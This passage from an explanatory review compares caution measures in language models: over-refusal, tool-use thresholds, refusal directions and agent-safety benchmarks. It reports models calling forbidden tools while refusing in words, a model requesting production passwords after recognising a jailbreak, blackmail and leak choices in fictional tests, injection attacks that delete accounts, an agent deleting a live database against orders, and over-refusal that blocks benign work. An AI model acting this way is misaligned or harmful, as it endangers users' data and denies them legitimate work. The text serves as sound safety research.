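| Slightly cold (−1) | Blanket (+1) | 0 | +1 | Yes |
| Slightly cold (−1) | Ice bath (−2) | −3 | −2 | No |
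| Very hot (+2) | Ice bath (−2) | 0 | +2 | Yes |
| Very hot (+2) | Blanket (+1) | +3 | −1 | No |
| Slightly hot (+1) | Ice bath (−2) | −1 | 0 | No |

A model can't do well by always approving of blankets and disapproving of ice baths, because the right answer for each depends on the situation. The main test has 1,880 questions, and the correct answer to half of them is Yes.

Dong and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers:

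P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a is the model's sensitivity, meaning how sharply its Yes answers increase as the evidence improves. The threshold τ is the value of ΔU at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Acting counts as the response, so a positive τ means the model is reluctant to act.

The study covered 44 open models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Many of the small ones barely distinguished helpful actions from harmful ones, which made their thresholds meaningless. Of the 21 models with a well-determined threshold when reasoning was switched off, 18 leaned against acting. The median model approved 47% of helpful actions and 15% of destructive ones.

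The sign of τ is more trustworthy than its exact value. Models responded to whether an action helped or harmed but hardly to how much. Nine of the 21 models also never approved half of the actions at any level of evidence, so their τ comes from a point on the fitted curve that their actual answers never reached.

Within FlipAct, the threshold looks like a stable property of each model. Models that approved more destructive actions also approved more actions that slightly overshot the goal, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The models ranked in much the same order under five rewordings of the question (correlations of 0.77 to 0.96). Model size alone does not determine the threshold, since two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10.

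But the correct answer is "No" for both destructive actions and overshoots, so a model that was merely biased toward answering "No" would appear cautious about both.

### A threshold or a preference for "No"?

To separate the two, Dong and colleagues reversed the question. They asked 16 models whether using the tool would be unwise, whether the person should avoid it, and whether it was a mistake, so that "No" meant the person should act. A model that is reluctant to act should switch to answering "Yes", whereas a model biased toward the word "No" will keep using it and seem eager to act.

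If τ_d is the real threshold and b is the preference for "No", then

threshold with the normal wording = τ_d + b

threshold with the reversed wording = τ_d − b

The average of the two measurements gives the real threshold, τ_d, and half the difference gives the preference for "No", b. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had a threshold of +3.07 with the normal wording and about −3.4 with the reversed wording. Its real threshold was therefore close to zero (−0.17), and its preference for "No" was large (+3.24). Google's gemma-2-27b had thresholds of +2.50 and about +3.1, so it leaned against acting under both wordings.

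Nearly all the apparent caution in three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B came from the word "No". The other 12 models stayed reluctant after the correction. The evidence is strongest for seven of them, whose thresholds were positive with all three reversed wordings. For the remaining five, the results were mixed or the curve didn't fit the answers to the reversed wordings.

A quarter of the models therefore had a response style that looked like caution.

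### Do reluctant models hold back elsewhere?

Dong and colleagues compared FlipAct with four other tests of when to act, using the 18 models that gave reliable results on all of them.

| Test | What counts as acting | Correlation of sensitivities | Correlation of thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Calling a function | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| When2Call | Calling a tool instead of asking, declining or answering directly | 0.67 | −0.01 |
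| QuestBench | Judging that a problem contains enough information to solve | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| When2Tool | Judging that a task needs a tool | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Models that were good at telling when to act on FlipAct were usually good at it elsewhere. Their reluctance to act didn't carry over in the same way. Even the correlation of 0.51 on BFCL fell to 0.21 without the three models that had the lowest FlipAct thresholds.

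For example, gemma-2-9b and Qwen3.5-9B had almost identical thresholds on FlipAct (+2.91 and +2.88), but on When2Call the Gemma model was reluctant to call tools (c = +0.76) and the Qwen model called them readily (c = −0.52). The Qwen model's reluctance on FlipAct was mostly a preference for "No", which When2Call doesn't offer as an answer. Word preferences don't explain the general pattern, though. In the published figures, the correlation between the 16 models' corrected thresholds and their When2Call results is still only about 0.1.

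With 18 models, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.47 to +0.46, so a moderate link could exist. The available responses also affect the threshold. Dong and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. When JEV judged whether calling a tool was right, it favoured calling far too often (c = −1.15). When it could choose between calling, asking and declining, it asked in most of the cases that needed a question, and its threshold moved to +0.02. A test without the option to ask can therefore make a model look reckless when it would have asked.

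These tests show that reluctance to use an ice bath is a poor predictor of reluctance to call a function. None of them includes harmful requests, so they can't show whether either kind of reluctance predicts refusal to help a burglar.

### Changing the threshold on purpose

Correlations compare different models. Dong and colleagues also changed the threshold within a single model and checked what else changed with it.

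A model's internal state at each word it processes is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these states over the questions a model answered Yes and over those it answered No. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and adding some of it to the model's state, a technique called steering, makes a Yes more likely. They then trained an unsteered copy of the model to reproduce the steered model's answer probabilities on 940 questions, a process called distillation. The training never used the correct answers, so it didn't directly teach the copy which tools help.

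In all four models the researchers trained, the threshold moved towards acting. Qwen3-8B's threshold went from +2.33 to −2.11, and a Mistral model's went from +3.47 to +0.19. No model's sensitivity changed significantly. On six other tests, the thresholds also moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and test that the researchers could score. The thresholds of copies trained with a random direction moved less every time.

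The result of 23 out of 23 is less impressive than it looks, because sixteen of the combinations used Yes-or-No questions, on which a preference for "Yes" looks the same as a readiness to act. The reversed FlipAct questions showed that most of the change was a preference for "Yes". After training, Qwen3-8B chose to act 30 percentage points more often with the normal wording but 11 points less often with the reversed wording.

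The other seven combinations had no "Yes" answer, and their thresholds moved by only 0.04 to 0.21. A change of 0.05 alters how often a model acts by at most two percentage points. To check whether a preference for the word "Yes" caused even these small shifts, Dong and colleagues trained copies of two models from a teacher that merely said "Yes" more often. Copies of the steered teacher moved further than these on both tests without a "Yes" answer, but in Qwen3-8B the preference for "Yes" alone produced half to three-quarters of the effect. The experiment supports a general readiness to act that affects several kinds of decision, but the effect is small once the preference for "Yes" is excluded.

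### How a shared mechanism can produce weak correlations

On a mixing desk, the master control raises the volume of every channel, and each channel also has its own slider. If we compared 18 desks, the ones with louder vocals might not have louder drums, because the sliders could differ much more between desks than the master controls.

A model's thresholds could work the same way:

threshold on a test = general caution + an adjustment for that kind of test

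If general caution has a standard deviation of 0.3 across models and the test-specific adjustments have a standard deviation of 0.9, the correlation between any two tests is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.9²), or 0.10. A study of 18 models would rarely detect a correlation that small. Yet lowering a model's general caution by 0.5 would lower its threshold on every test by 0.5.

If this is right, a developer who makes a model bolder at one task should expect some change in its behavior on others, but an auditor who measures caution on one test learns little about the model's caution on another. The distillation experiment doesn't prove that existing models differ in this general component, though. Similarly, alcohol makes people worse at both driving and darts, but that doesn't mean sober people who drive badly also play darts badly.

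### Refusal inside the model

Researchers can also look for a shared mechanism in a model's internal states. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) seemed to find one. Removing one direction from the states of open chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of AI safety across languages, describes a later experiment in which Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness direction appeared at the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction appeared just after it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass safety training, suppressed refusal even though the model still internally represented the request as harmful. This resembles the distinction between sensitivity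 and threshold, since a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three open models, some concerning safety and others concerning missing information or abilities the model lacked. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations. In Gemma, the typical similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But steering a model along any of them made its refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. A direction taken from incomplete requests made the model say briefly that it was confused, while one taken from requests for hateful text made it moralise.

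Removing directions made refusal look less unified. Without the safety direction, models stopped most safety refusals but still declined 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. In a separate test on a mixture of all 11 kinds, removing the direction for any one kind stopped at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, while removing a direction computed from all the kinds together stopped 81%. The safety direction seems much weaker in the second test, which makes the two results hard to reconcile in detail. But both suggest that refusal has a common component and several specific ones, as did the earlier comparison of refusals over danger with refusals over missing knowledge.

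Declining to use a tool seems to involve yet another mechanism. In three models, Dong and colleagues took the direction they used to steer tool calls and removed whatever it shared with the directions for refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and general engagement. The remaining direction kept over two-thirds of its effect on tool calls. Weakening only the refusal direction might therefore leave much of a model's reluctance to use tools in place. The experiments on refusal directions also covered only chat, and refusal signals could differ during tool use.

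### Words that set off refusals

A shared mechanism for refusal could still respond to the wrong things. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how single words change refusals in eight open models. They took 130 harmful prompts that all eight had answered and added to the end of each an unrelated word associated with harm. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In a related test, one of the models still refused more often on prompts where it could correctly name the stray word in a separate chat.

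In each model, these words acted through one shared direction. Subtracting it removed between 41% and 92% of the extra refusals. Zhang and colleagues then used the direction to rank tens of thousands of words. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes pushed hardest towards refusal. Words such as "poetic" and "whimsical" pushed towards compliance, because the model carried out the request in that style. Words like "educational" and "professional" didn't reduce refusals, as the researchers had guessed they would.

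Replacing the most alarming word in a harmless request with a synonym lowered refusals by 5 to 29 points on OR-Bench's hard prompts. The same method lowered refusals of harmful requests by 8 to 23 points, although the answers became only slightly more harmful. At least some of the tested models' caution is therefore a reaction to vocabulary, which is the response style that critics describe.

Differences in vocabulary between tests may also help explain why caution scores correlate weakly across them. The word rankings of different models agreed only moderately, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.81, so two benchmarks with different vocabularies could rank the same models differently even if each model had a single mechanism for refusing.

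### How training changes the threshold

A disposition should stay fairly stable when irrelevant details of the prompt change. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examines how post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, affects a model's thresholds. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, so the study tested how models set thresholds in general, not how cautious they are.

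Some prompts gave the share of AI-written texts as 20% and others as 80%. Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds of AI authorship from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal judge would raise its log odds by ln 16, or 2.77. The six base models moved by only 6% to 51% of this amount. After post-training, five of the six moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. Part of the increase came from post-trained models giving more extreme odds about everything. Just changing the order of the two answers in the prompt also moved the threshold, by 0.78 on average.

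Laubrock concludes that a threshold is a property of a model and its prompt together. Refusal thresholds may be more stable, since Gupta and Tanwisuth found that they differed far more between models than between system prompts. Post-training also made the models slightly worse at the task, lowering d' by an average of 0.34, so developers can't assume it changes only the threshold.

Training can also strengthen one kind of caution while weakening another. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which have no definite answer. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dose per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Asking for the weight or pointing out that it is missing counts as abstaining. No model was best on every set. Abstention was nearly perfect on one set of questions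 that nobody can answer and close to zero on a set of medical questions with missing details.

Kirichenko and colleagues followed one series of models through the stages of post-training. Training on example answers and human preferences improved most kinds of abstention but made the models worse at noticing when a question lacked necessary context. A final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention overall. If abstention depended on a single general level of caution, all kinds would have changed in the same direction.

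Training models to reason at length had a similar drawback. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the versions they came from, even on math and science questions, where their answers had become more accurate. They often made up the missing information. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, which suggests they sometimes detected a problem and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that the internal states of reasoning models differ between solvable and unsolvable problems, even when the models fail to abstain.

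Those models date from 2025 or earlier. FlipAct offers newer evidence from ten models that can answer with or without reasoning. Switching reasoning on improved sensitivity only in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. It moved the threshold significantly towards acting in four models, including Qwen3.5-27B, whose threshold fell from +2.67 to +1.57. But three of those four belong to the Qwen3.5 family, whose reluctance was mostly a preference for the word "No", so reasoning may have weakened that preference without making the models readier to act.

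## Does caution in chat predict safe behaviour in agents?

Psychologists needed evidence from outside the questionnaire to decide whether a response style mattered. For AI models, an obvious source of such evidence is their behaviour as agents. Agents act through tool calls, which are structured instructions to other software, such as to open a patient's record or send a payment. If refusing in chat reflects a real disposition to avoid harm, a model that refuses a request there should also refuse when it has the tools to carry it out.

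### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts came in matched sets of three: an ordinary chat request, a version with tools available, and a version with tools and added pressure or jailbreak-style framing. Half the sets contained harmful requests, such as pulling a patient's full record without going through the access procedure. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected health data or skipping a required approval.

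The five open models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. With tools available and no added pressure, they made an unsafe call for 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused. The last column of the table covers the harmful requests each model did not refuse in chat, and its figures are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Unsafe call after not refusing in chat |
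|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |

A model's refusal rate in chat is a poor predictor of how safely it acts compared with other models. Qwen and Command R refused similar shares of the harmful requests, but Qwen was five times as likely as Command R to make an unsafe call for a request it had refused. Within each of the five models, though, unsafe calls were less likely for requests the model had refused in chat than for those it had not. For Llama, the rate was about half.

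Prompt wording may explain part of the gap, because the tool versions named specific tools and the chat versions did not. Llama's place in the ranking is also uncertain, because its unsafe-call rate was 29% in the main test but 45% to 61% in the later experiments on its internal states. The other models' rates changed much less.

### Acting less or acting more safely?

Command R has the lowest unsafe-call rate, but it seldom uses tools. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It called one for 40% of the benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Gupta and colleagues conclude that its low unsafe-call rate partly reflects how rarely it calls tools.

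Signal detection theory can separate a model's reluctance to act (c) from its ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones (d'). If calling a tool counts as the response, a positive c means reluctance to act. In the baseline runs of a later experiment, Command R called tools for 42% of benign requests and 12% of harmful ones, giving a d' of 0.97 and a c of +0.69. Llama called them for 93% and 77%, giving a d' of 0.74 and a c of −1.11. Command R was slightly better at telling the two kinds of request apart, but the models differed mainly in their threshold for acting. In chat, Qwen refused most harmful requests and almost no benign ones, but this ability to separate them hardly carried over to its actions. It called tools for 66% of benign requests and 61% of harmful ones, a d' of only 0.13.

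Gupta and colleagues then looked inside the models for the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described. The signal along this direction was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and a weak signal predicted an unsafe call fairly well (AUC 0.76 to 0.86). Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases the model made no call instead of a safe one. When the models still called a tool, 80% to 96% of the calls were unsafe.

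Making the signal even stronger also suppressed useful work. In Mistral and Llama, the strength that removed nearly all unsafe tool calls also removed 87% to 90% of the calls for benign requests. Lower strengths were sometimes more selective, and one cut Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing its benign tool use. Making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, but suppression becomes a problem when the agent also stops doing legitimate work.

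### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In one transcript, Gemma told a user that it could not pull a patient's record without a proper request, but in the same reply it called the tool that retrieves the record, with the option for protected health information switched on.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had already measured this behaviour in six models at or near the frontier in early 2026, using jailbreak scenarios in six regulated fields and varying the system prompt. Even when the prompt told models to check that an action was authorised, there were 219 runs in which a model made a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final message. Under that prompt, the share of written refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, the share for GPT-5.2 reached 79%.

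Some of these runs are less contradictory than they look. The tool call comes before the final message, so a model may have opened a confidential record, realised what it was and declined to pass it on. That is better than leaking the record, but the model still accessed data it should not have.

Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs under the neutral prompt, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of this gap to tool avoidance, because Claude called no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. This second comparison is unfair to Claude, because in four of the six fields any call to a tool that accessed data counted as forbidden, so calling nothing was almost the only safe response. We would need to compare Claude's tool avoidance here with how often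 it used the tools for legitimate requests to tell whether it was holding back from forbidden calls or was just reluctant to use tools.

Recognising danger did not always stop a model from acting. In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the prompt was a jailbreak attempt and that it would follow security practices. It then requested four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would block the request if the user lacked permission. *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a similar mismatch between refusals and proposed actions, which it calls "cognitive-action decoupling".

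The mismatch also appears without jailbreaks. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models a tool that fetches a web page, then asked them to use a page for one of 296 harmful purposes. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the calls they made for these requests. Fetching a page does little damage by itself, so this is a milder failure than sending a payment while refusing to send it.

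Models could also give harmful answers without using the tool. Judged by tool calls alone, Mistral-7B seemed the most cautious of the seven models, because it fetched the page for only 8% of the harmful requests. But when it did not fetch the page, it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge 64.5% of the time.

### Can training in chat make agents safer?

These results show that a model's refusals don't always match its actions, but the two may still be related. Nawal and colleagues tested the link by training each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. None of the training examples included a tool call.

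After training, three of the seven models fetched pages for fewer harmful requests, with reductions of 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and still used the tool for 95% to 99% of benign requests. Training these three to refuse in words also changed how they used the tool. Of the other four, one used the tool less for benign requests, two stopped using it for benign requests altogether, and one produced broken output. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, so they call the experiment a pilot.

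The software around a model can also undo its refusals. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) compared models on their own with the same models inside five scientific agent systems. Each model was given 50 plainly harmful chemistry requests and failed a request if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer. GPT-5.2 failed 2% of the requests on its own, 24% inside a system called Biomni and 72% inside one called DrugAgent. GPT-6-Luna, a newer model, did no worse inside any of the five systems than on its own. A chat score may therefore predict an agent's behaviour well for one combination of model and software and badly for another.

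### Can one agent-safety score replace another?

A developer could skip chat tests and choose a model by its score on an agent-safety benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such scores are interchangeable by running up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, an attack called prompt injection.

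R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe. If that share is π, then

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, the share of unsafe records (π) is 0.527, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. R-Judge includes many safe records, but F1 gives no direct credit for recognising them, so it still rewards labelling every record unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average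 of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives that strategy 0.5, the same as guessing.

The benchmarks also ranked models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, yet it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may score well partly because it can't complete the tasks.

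Across 18 models, avoiding harm on AgentHarm had almost no correlation with recognising safe records on R-Judge (+0.02). Among the first seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which suggested that safer agents were more likely to mistake safe records for unsafe ones. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

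Wang and colleagues then compared the scores with three other outcomes: success at customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusing harmful requests in chat despite jailbreaks. They adjusted every correlation for the models' results on two tests of academic knowledge.

| Safety score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
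| R-Judge, safe records recognised | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and jailbreak resistance was statistically significant. Resampling whole developers instead of single models gives it a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Wang and colleagues point out that both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is not evidence about safety in general. But one test takes place in chat and the other gives the model tools, so the result is good evidence that refusing harmful requests in chat predicts refusing, or at least failing, harmful tasks as an agent.

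The blackmail scenarios involve a different kind of risk, because nobody asks the model to do anything harmful. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. No safety benchmark clearly predicted these differences. Models with more academic knowledge initially seemed to behave worse, but the correlation between knowledge and safe choices weakened from −0.44 among 21 models to −0.16 among 40.

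### Do models that over-refuse cause less harm?

The audit's most direct test of general caution used XSTest's harmless prompts. If over-refusal reflects a protective disposition, models that refuse more of these prompts should behave more safely elsewhere. After adjustment for knowledge, over-refusal correlated at −0.01 with safety on AgentHarm and at +0.11 with avoiding blackmail and leaks.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that chat over-refusal protects people from harmful agents. The AgentHarm comparison had 17 models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5. Most of the models also over-refused at similar rates. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of the harmless prompts and o3-mini refused 30%, while none of the others refused more than 15%. Those two models ranked second and fourth of 18 on AgentHarm, and o3-mini almost never chose blackmail. Two models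 are very little evidence, but a sample with more variation in over-refusal might give a different result.

### Can a refusal score establish that an agent is safe?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal scores are the wrong kind of evidence about agent safety, however well researchers measure them. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a test can judge the text alone. But the safety of an action depends on how the authority the agent uses compares with the authority the user granted. Deleting a user account, for example, may be routine or disastrous depending on who authorised it.

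They split safe action into three conditions. The agent must do what the user wanted (competence), stay within the authority it was given (restraint), and ignore instructions from attackers (resistance). Restraint requires that

authority used ⊆ authority granted

Suppose a user asks two agents to tidy one folder. Both finish the job, but one uses a tool limited to that folder and the other uses a tool with access to the whole account. A test that records only whether each agent refused would score them the same, although the second agent exceeded its authority.

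Li and Zhao also describe a model that developers had trained to reject prompt injections. It did well on a standard benchmark but deleted user accounts in 78% of attacks that presented the deletion as a quality check. The original model, without this training, refused the example they quote. The attacks contained none of the wording that the training had taught the model to distrust. Li and Zhao conclude that developers should limit an agent's permissions with software outside the model instead of trying to train the model to act safely.

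A refusal score can't prove that an agent stays within its authority, because it doesn't record what the agent is authorised to do. It could still predict whether the agent does so, just as a smoke detector's alarm is good evidence of a fire even though the detector doesn't measure flames.

Users often state the limits of what they authorise in the conversation, and an agent that is unsure can ask. It therefore goes too far to claim that training cannot make a model act safely because the model never sees what the user authorised. The original model in the account-deletion example refused without any outside control, so it must have had some useful judgement. Nawal and colleagues also trained three models successfully, which suggests that training can affect actions. Permission limits are still valuable because they work even when the model's judgement fails.

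Defenders of the disposition reading also reply that nearly all these studies measure whether a model refuses, while general caution also includes asking questions, confirming and choosing a smaller step. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which examines how agents act when a task carries risk, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused at similar rates but differed in safety. When agents had no safe way to complete a task, they avoided harm by refusing, asking for clarification, seeking confirmation or offering an alternative.

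A weak link between chat refusals and safe action shows that the chat score is a poor measure of caution in action, though such caution may still be useful. Those who defend caution as a real disposition would also have to show that caution in action is consistent. The FlipAct results offer little evidence of this, since reluctance to act on one test hardly predicted reluctance on most of the others.

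### Has anyone compared caution with real incidents?

No published study seems to have compared models' caution scores with the harm they cause in real use, although records of that harm exist. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 487 events and separates those that hurt someone from demonstrations of what an attacker could do. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collected 547 confirmed safety failures of coding agents and found that the most serious ones happened during ordinary tasks, without misuse.

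Refusing harmful requests would not have prevented failures of that kind, because the requests were harmless. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 72 incidents that caused real harm, 62 of which involved no attacker. In one well-known case, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database while under orders to change nothing.

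Researchers rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, each with a matched control that removed only the suspected hazard. In the replica of the Replit incident, the agent has to fix a bug in a program whose tests erase the live database. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. Across all the replicas, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it.

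Two of the remedies they tried are relevant to caution. A warning that named the hazard reduced harm in all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas restating the rule left most of the harm in place. Naming the specific hazard therefore helped much more than a general reminder to be careful. When the agent had to get the user's confirmation, the models caused no harm even without such a warning, because the user had a chance to stop the mistake. But the experimenters imposed the confirmation step, so the result doesn't show that models which choose to ask more often cause fewer accidents.

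Counting the incidents for each model would not answer that question. A popular model will appear in more reports because it is used more, and companies may give their most trusted model the riskiest jobs. Raw benchmark failures have a similar problem because, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains, a 1% failure rate matters much more in a situation that arises every day than in a rare one.

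A study that could settle the matter would first measure each model's caution by its refusals of harmless chat requests, its reluctance to use tools, and how often it asks questions or pauses during routine agent work. It would also measure capability and the ability to recognise danger. The researchers would then record their predictions before running the models on replicas of real incidents and on matched controls without the hazard. The controls are needed because an agent can avoid deleting a database by doing nothing, and agents can also hold up work that the user has authorised. Useful caution should reduce harm when the hazard is present without causing many needless stops when it is absent.

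The next step would be to check the predictions against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that this is possible for chat. They gave unreleased OpenAI models the openings of real conversations, measured how often the models misbehaved, and compared the results with about 1.3 million conversations from deployment. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed substantially, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from difficult prompts. The method still made large errors, and one form of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. A version for agents would need to count harmful actions per task and give every model similar permissions.

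A correlational study would need about 47 independent models to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, and there are probably too few unrelated model families for that. Researchers who can retrain a model could instead compare more and less cautious copies of it on the same replicas. They would need to change chat refusals in one set of copies and the tendency to ask before acting in another, because the two may have different effects. If copies that ask more often destroy less data and copies that refuse more in chat do not, developers could reduce chat refusals without making their agents more dangerous, as long as the training left the tendency to ask intact.

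## Why do theories of safe learning favour conservative agents?

Refusals in chat may be a poor guide to how agents behave, but developers could still have good reason to build cautious agents. Research on how machines learn from experience offers an argument that doesn't depend on safety benchmarks. In mathematical models and a few small experiments, agents that hold back when unsure make fewer mistakes they can't undo.

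### Rewards, policies and irreversible mistakes

Most of this research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less.

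An agent can go wrong because it misjudges what an action will do, or because its designers wrote a reward that omits something they care about. Neither problem is serious if the damage can be undone. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward was badly specified. The designers can correct the reward immediately, but the equipment stays broken.

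An agent cannot learn about every danger by trial and error. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites an earlier proof that an agent guaranteed to find the best policy in every possible environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. An agent that could do permanent damage therefore has to leave some sequences untried.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

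The simplest case for caution comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as logs of human driving, and can't experiment. Suppose a delivery company's records show that route A earned an average reward of 0.70 over 400 trips and route B earned 0.80 over four trips. An agent that picks the highest average will choose B, although four good trips may have been luck. If the records include many rarely used routes, the best average is especially likely to be due to luck. Because the agent learns only from records, it can't discover the mistake by trying the route.

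Pessimism means valuing an action by a low estimate of its outcome when the agent is uncertain. *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that, in simple settings, the uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is how many times the action appears in the records. If the agent subtracts 1/√n from each route's average, route A (n = 400) scores 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 and route B (n = 4) scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, so the agent picks A.

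This rule limits how much the agent can lose by choosing the wrong route. Suppose each route's true value is within its margin of 1/√n. The chosen route is then worth at least its low estimate, which is at least as high as the best route's low estimate. The best route's low estimate is at most two margins below its true value, so the agent loses at most twice the best route's margin, however little it knows about the other routes. If A is the best, the loss is at most 0.10. If B is the best, the guarantee is nearly useless and the agent may never find out what it missed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) concludes that, in general, a pessimistic agent needs good data about only one good policy. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that, in one well-studied class of problems, no method can do much better with the same data.

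The standard practical method is conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A Q-value is an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking a certain action in a certain situation. Errors in Q-values spread, because the estimate for one action depends on estimates for the actions that come after it. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the usual prediction error during training:

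penalty = α × (average Q-value of actions the new policy prefers − average Q-value of actions in the records)

Minimising this penalty lowers the estimates for actions that look valuable but rarely appear in the records. If α is large enough, the policy's estimated value will, with high probability, be no higher than its true value. The α needed for this falls as the records grow, so an agent with more data needs less caution. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the method often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods. Caution improved performance here because the other agents had lost so much reward by choosing overestimated actions.

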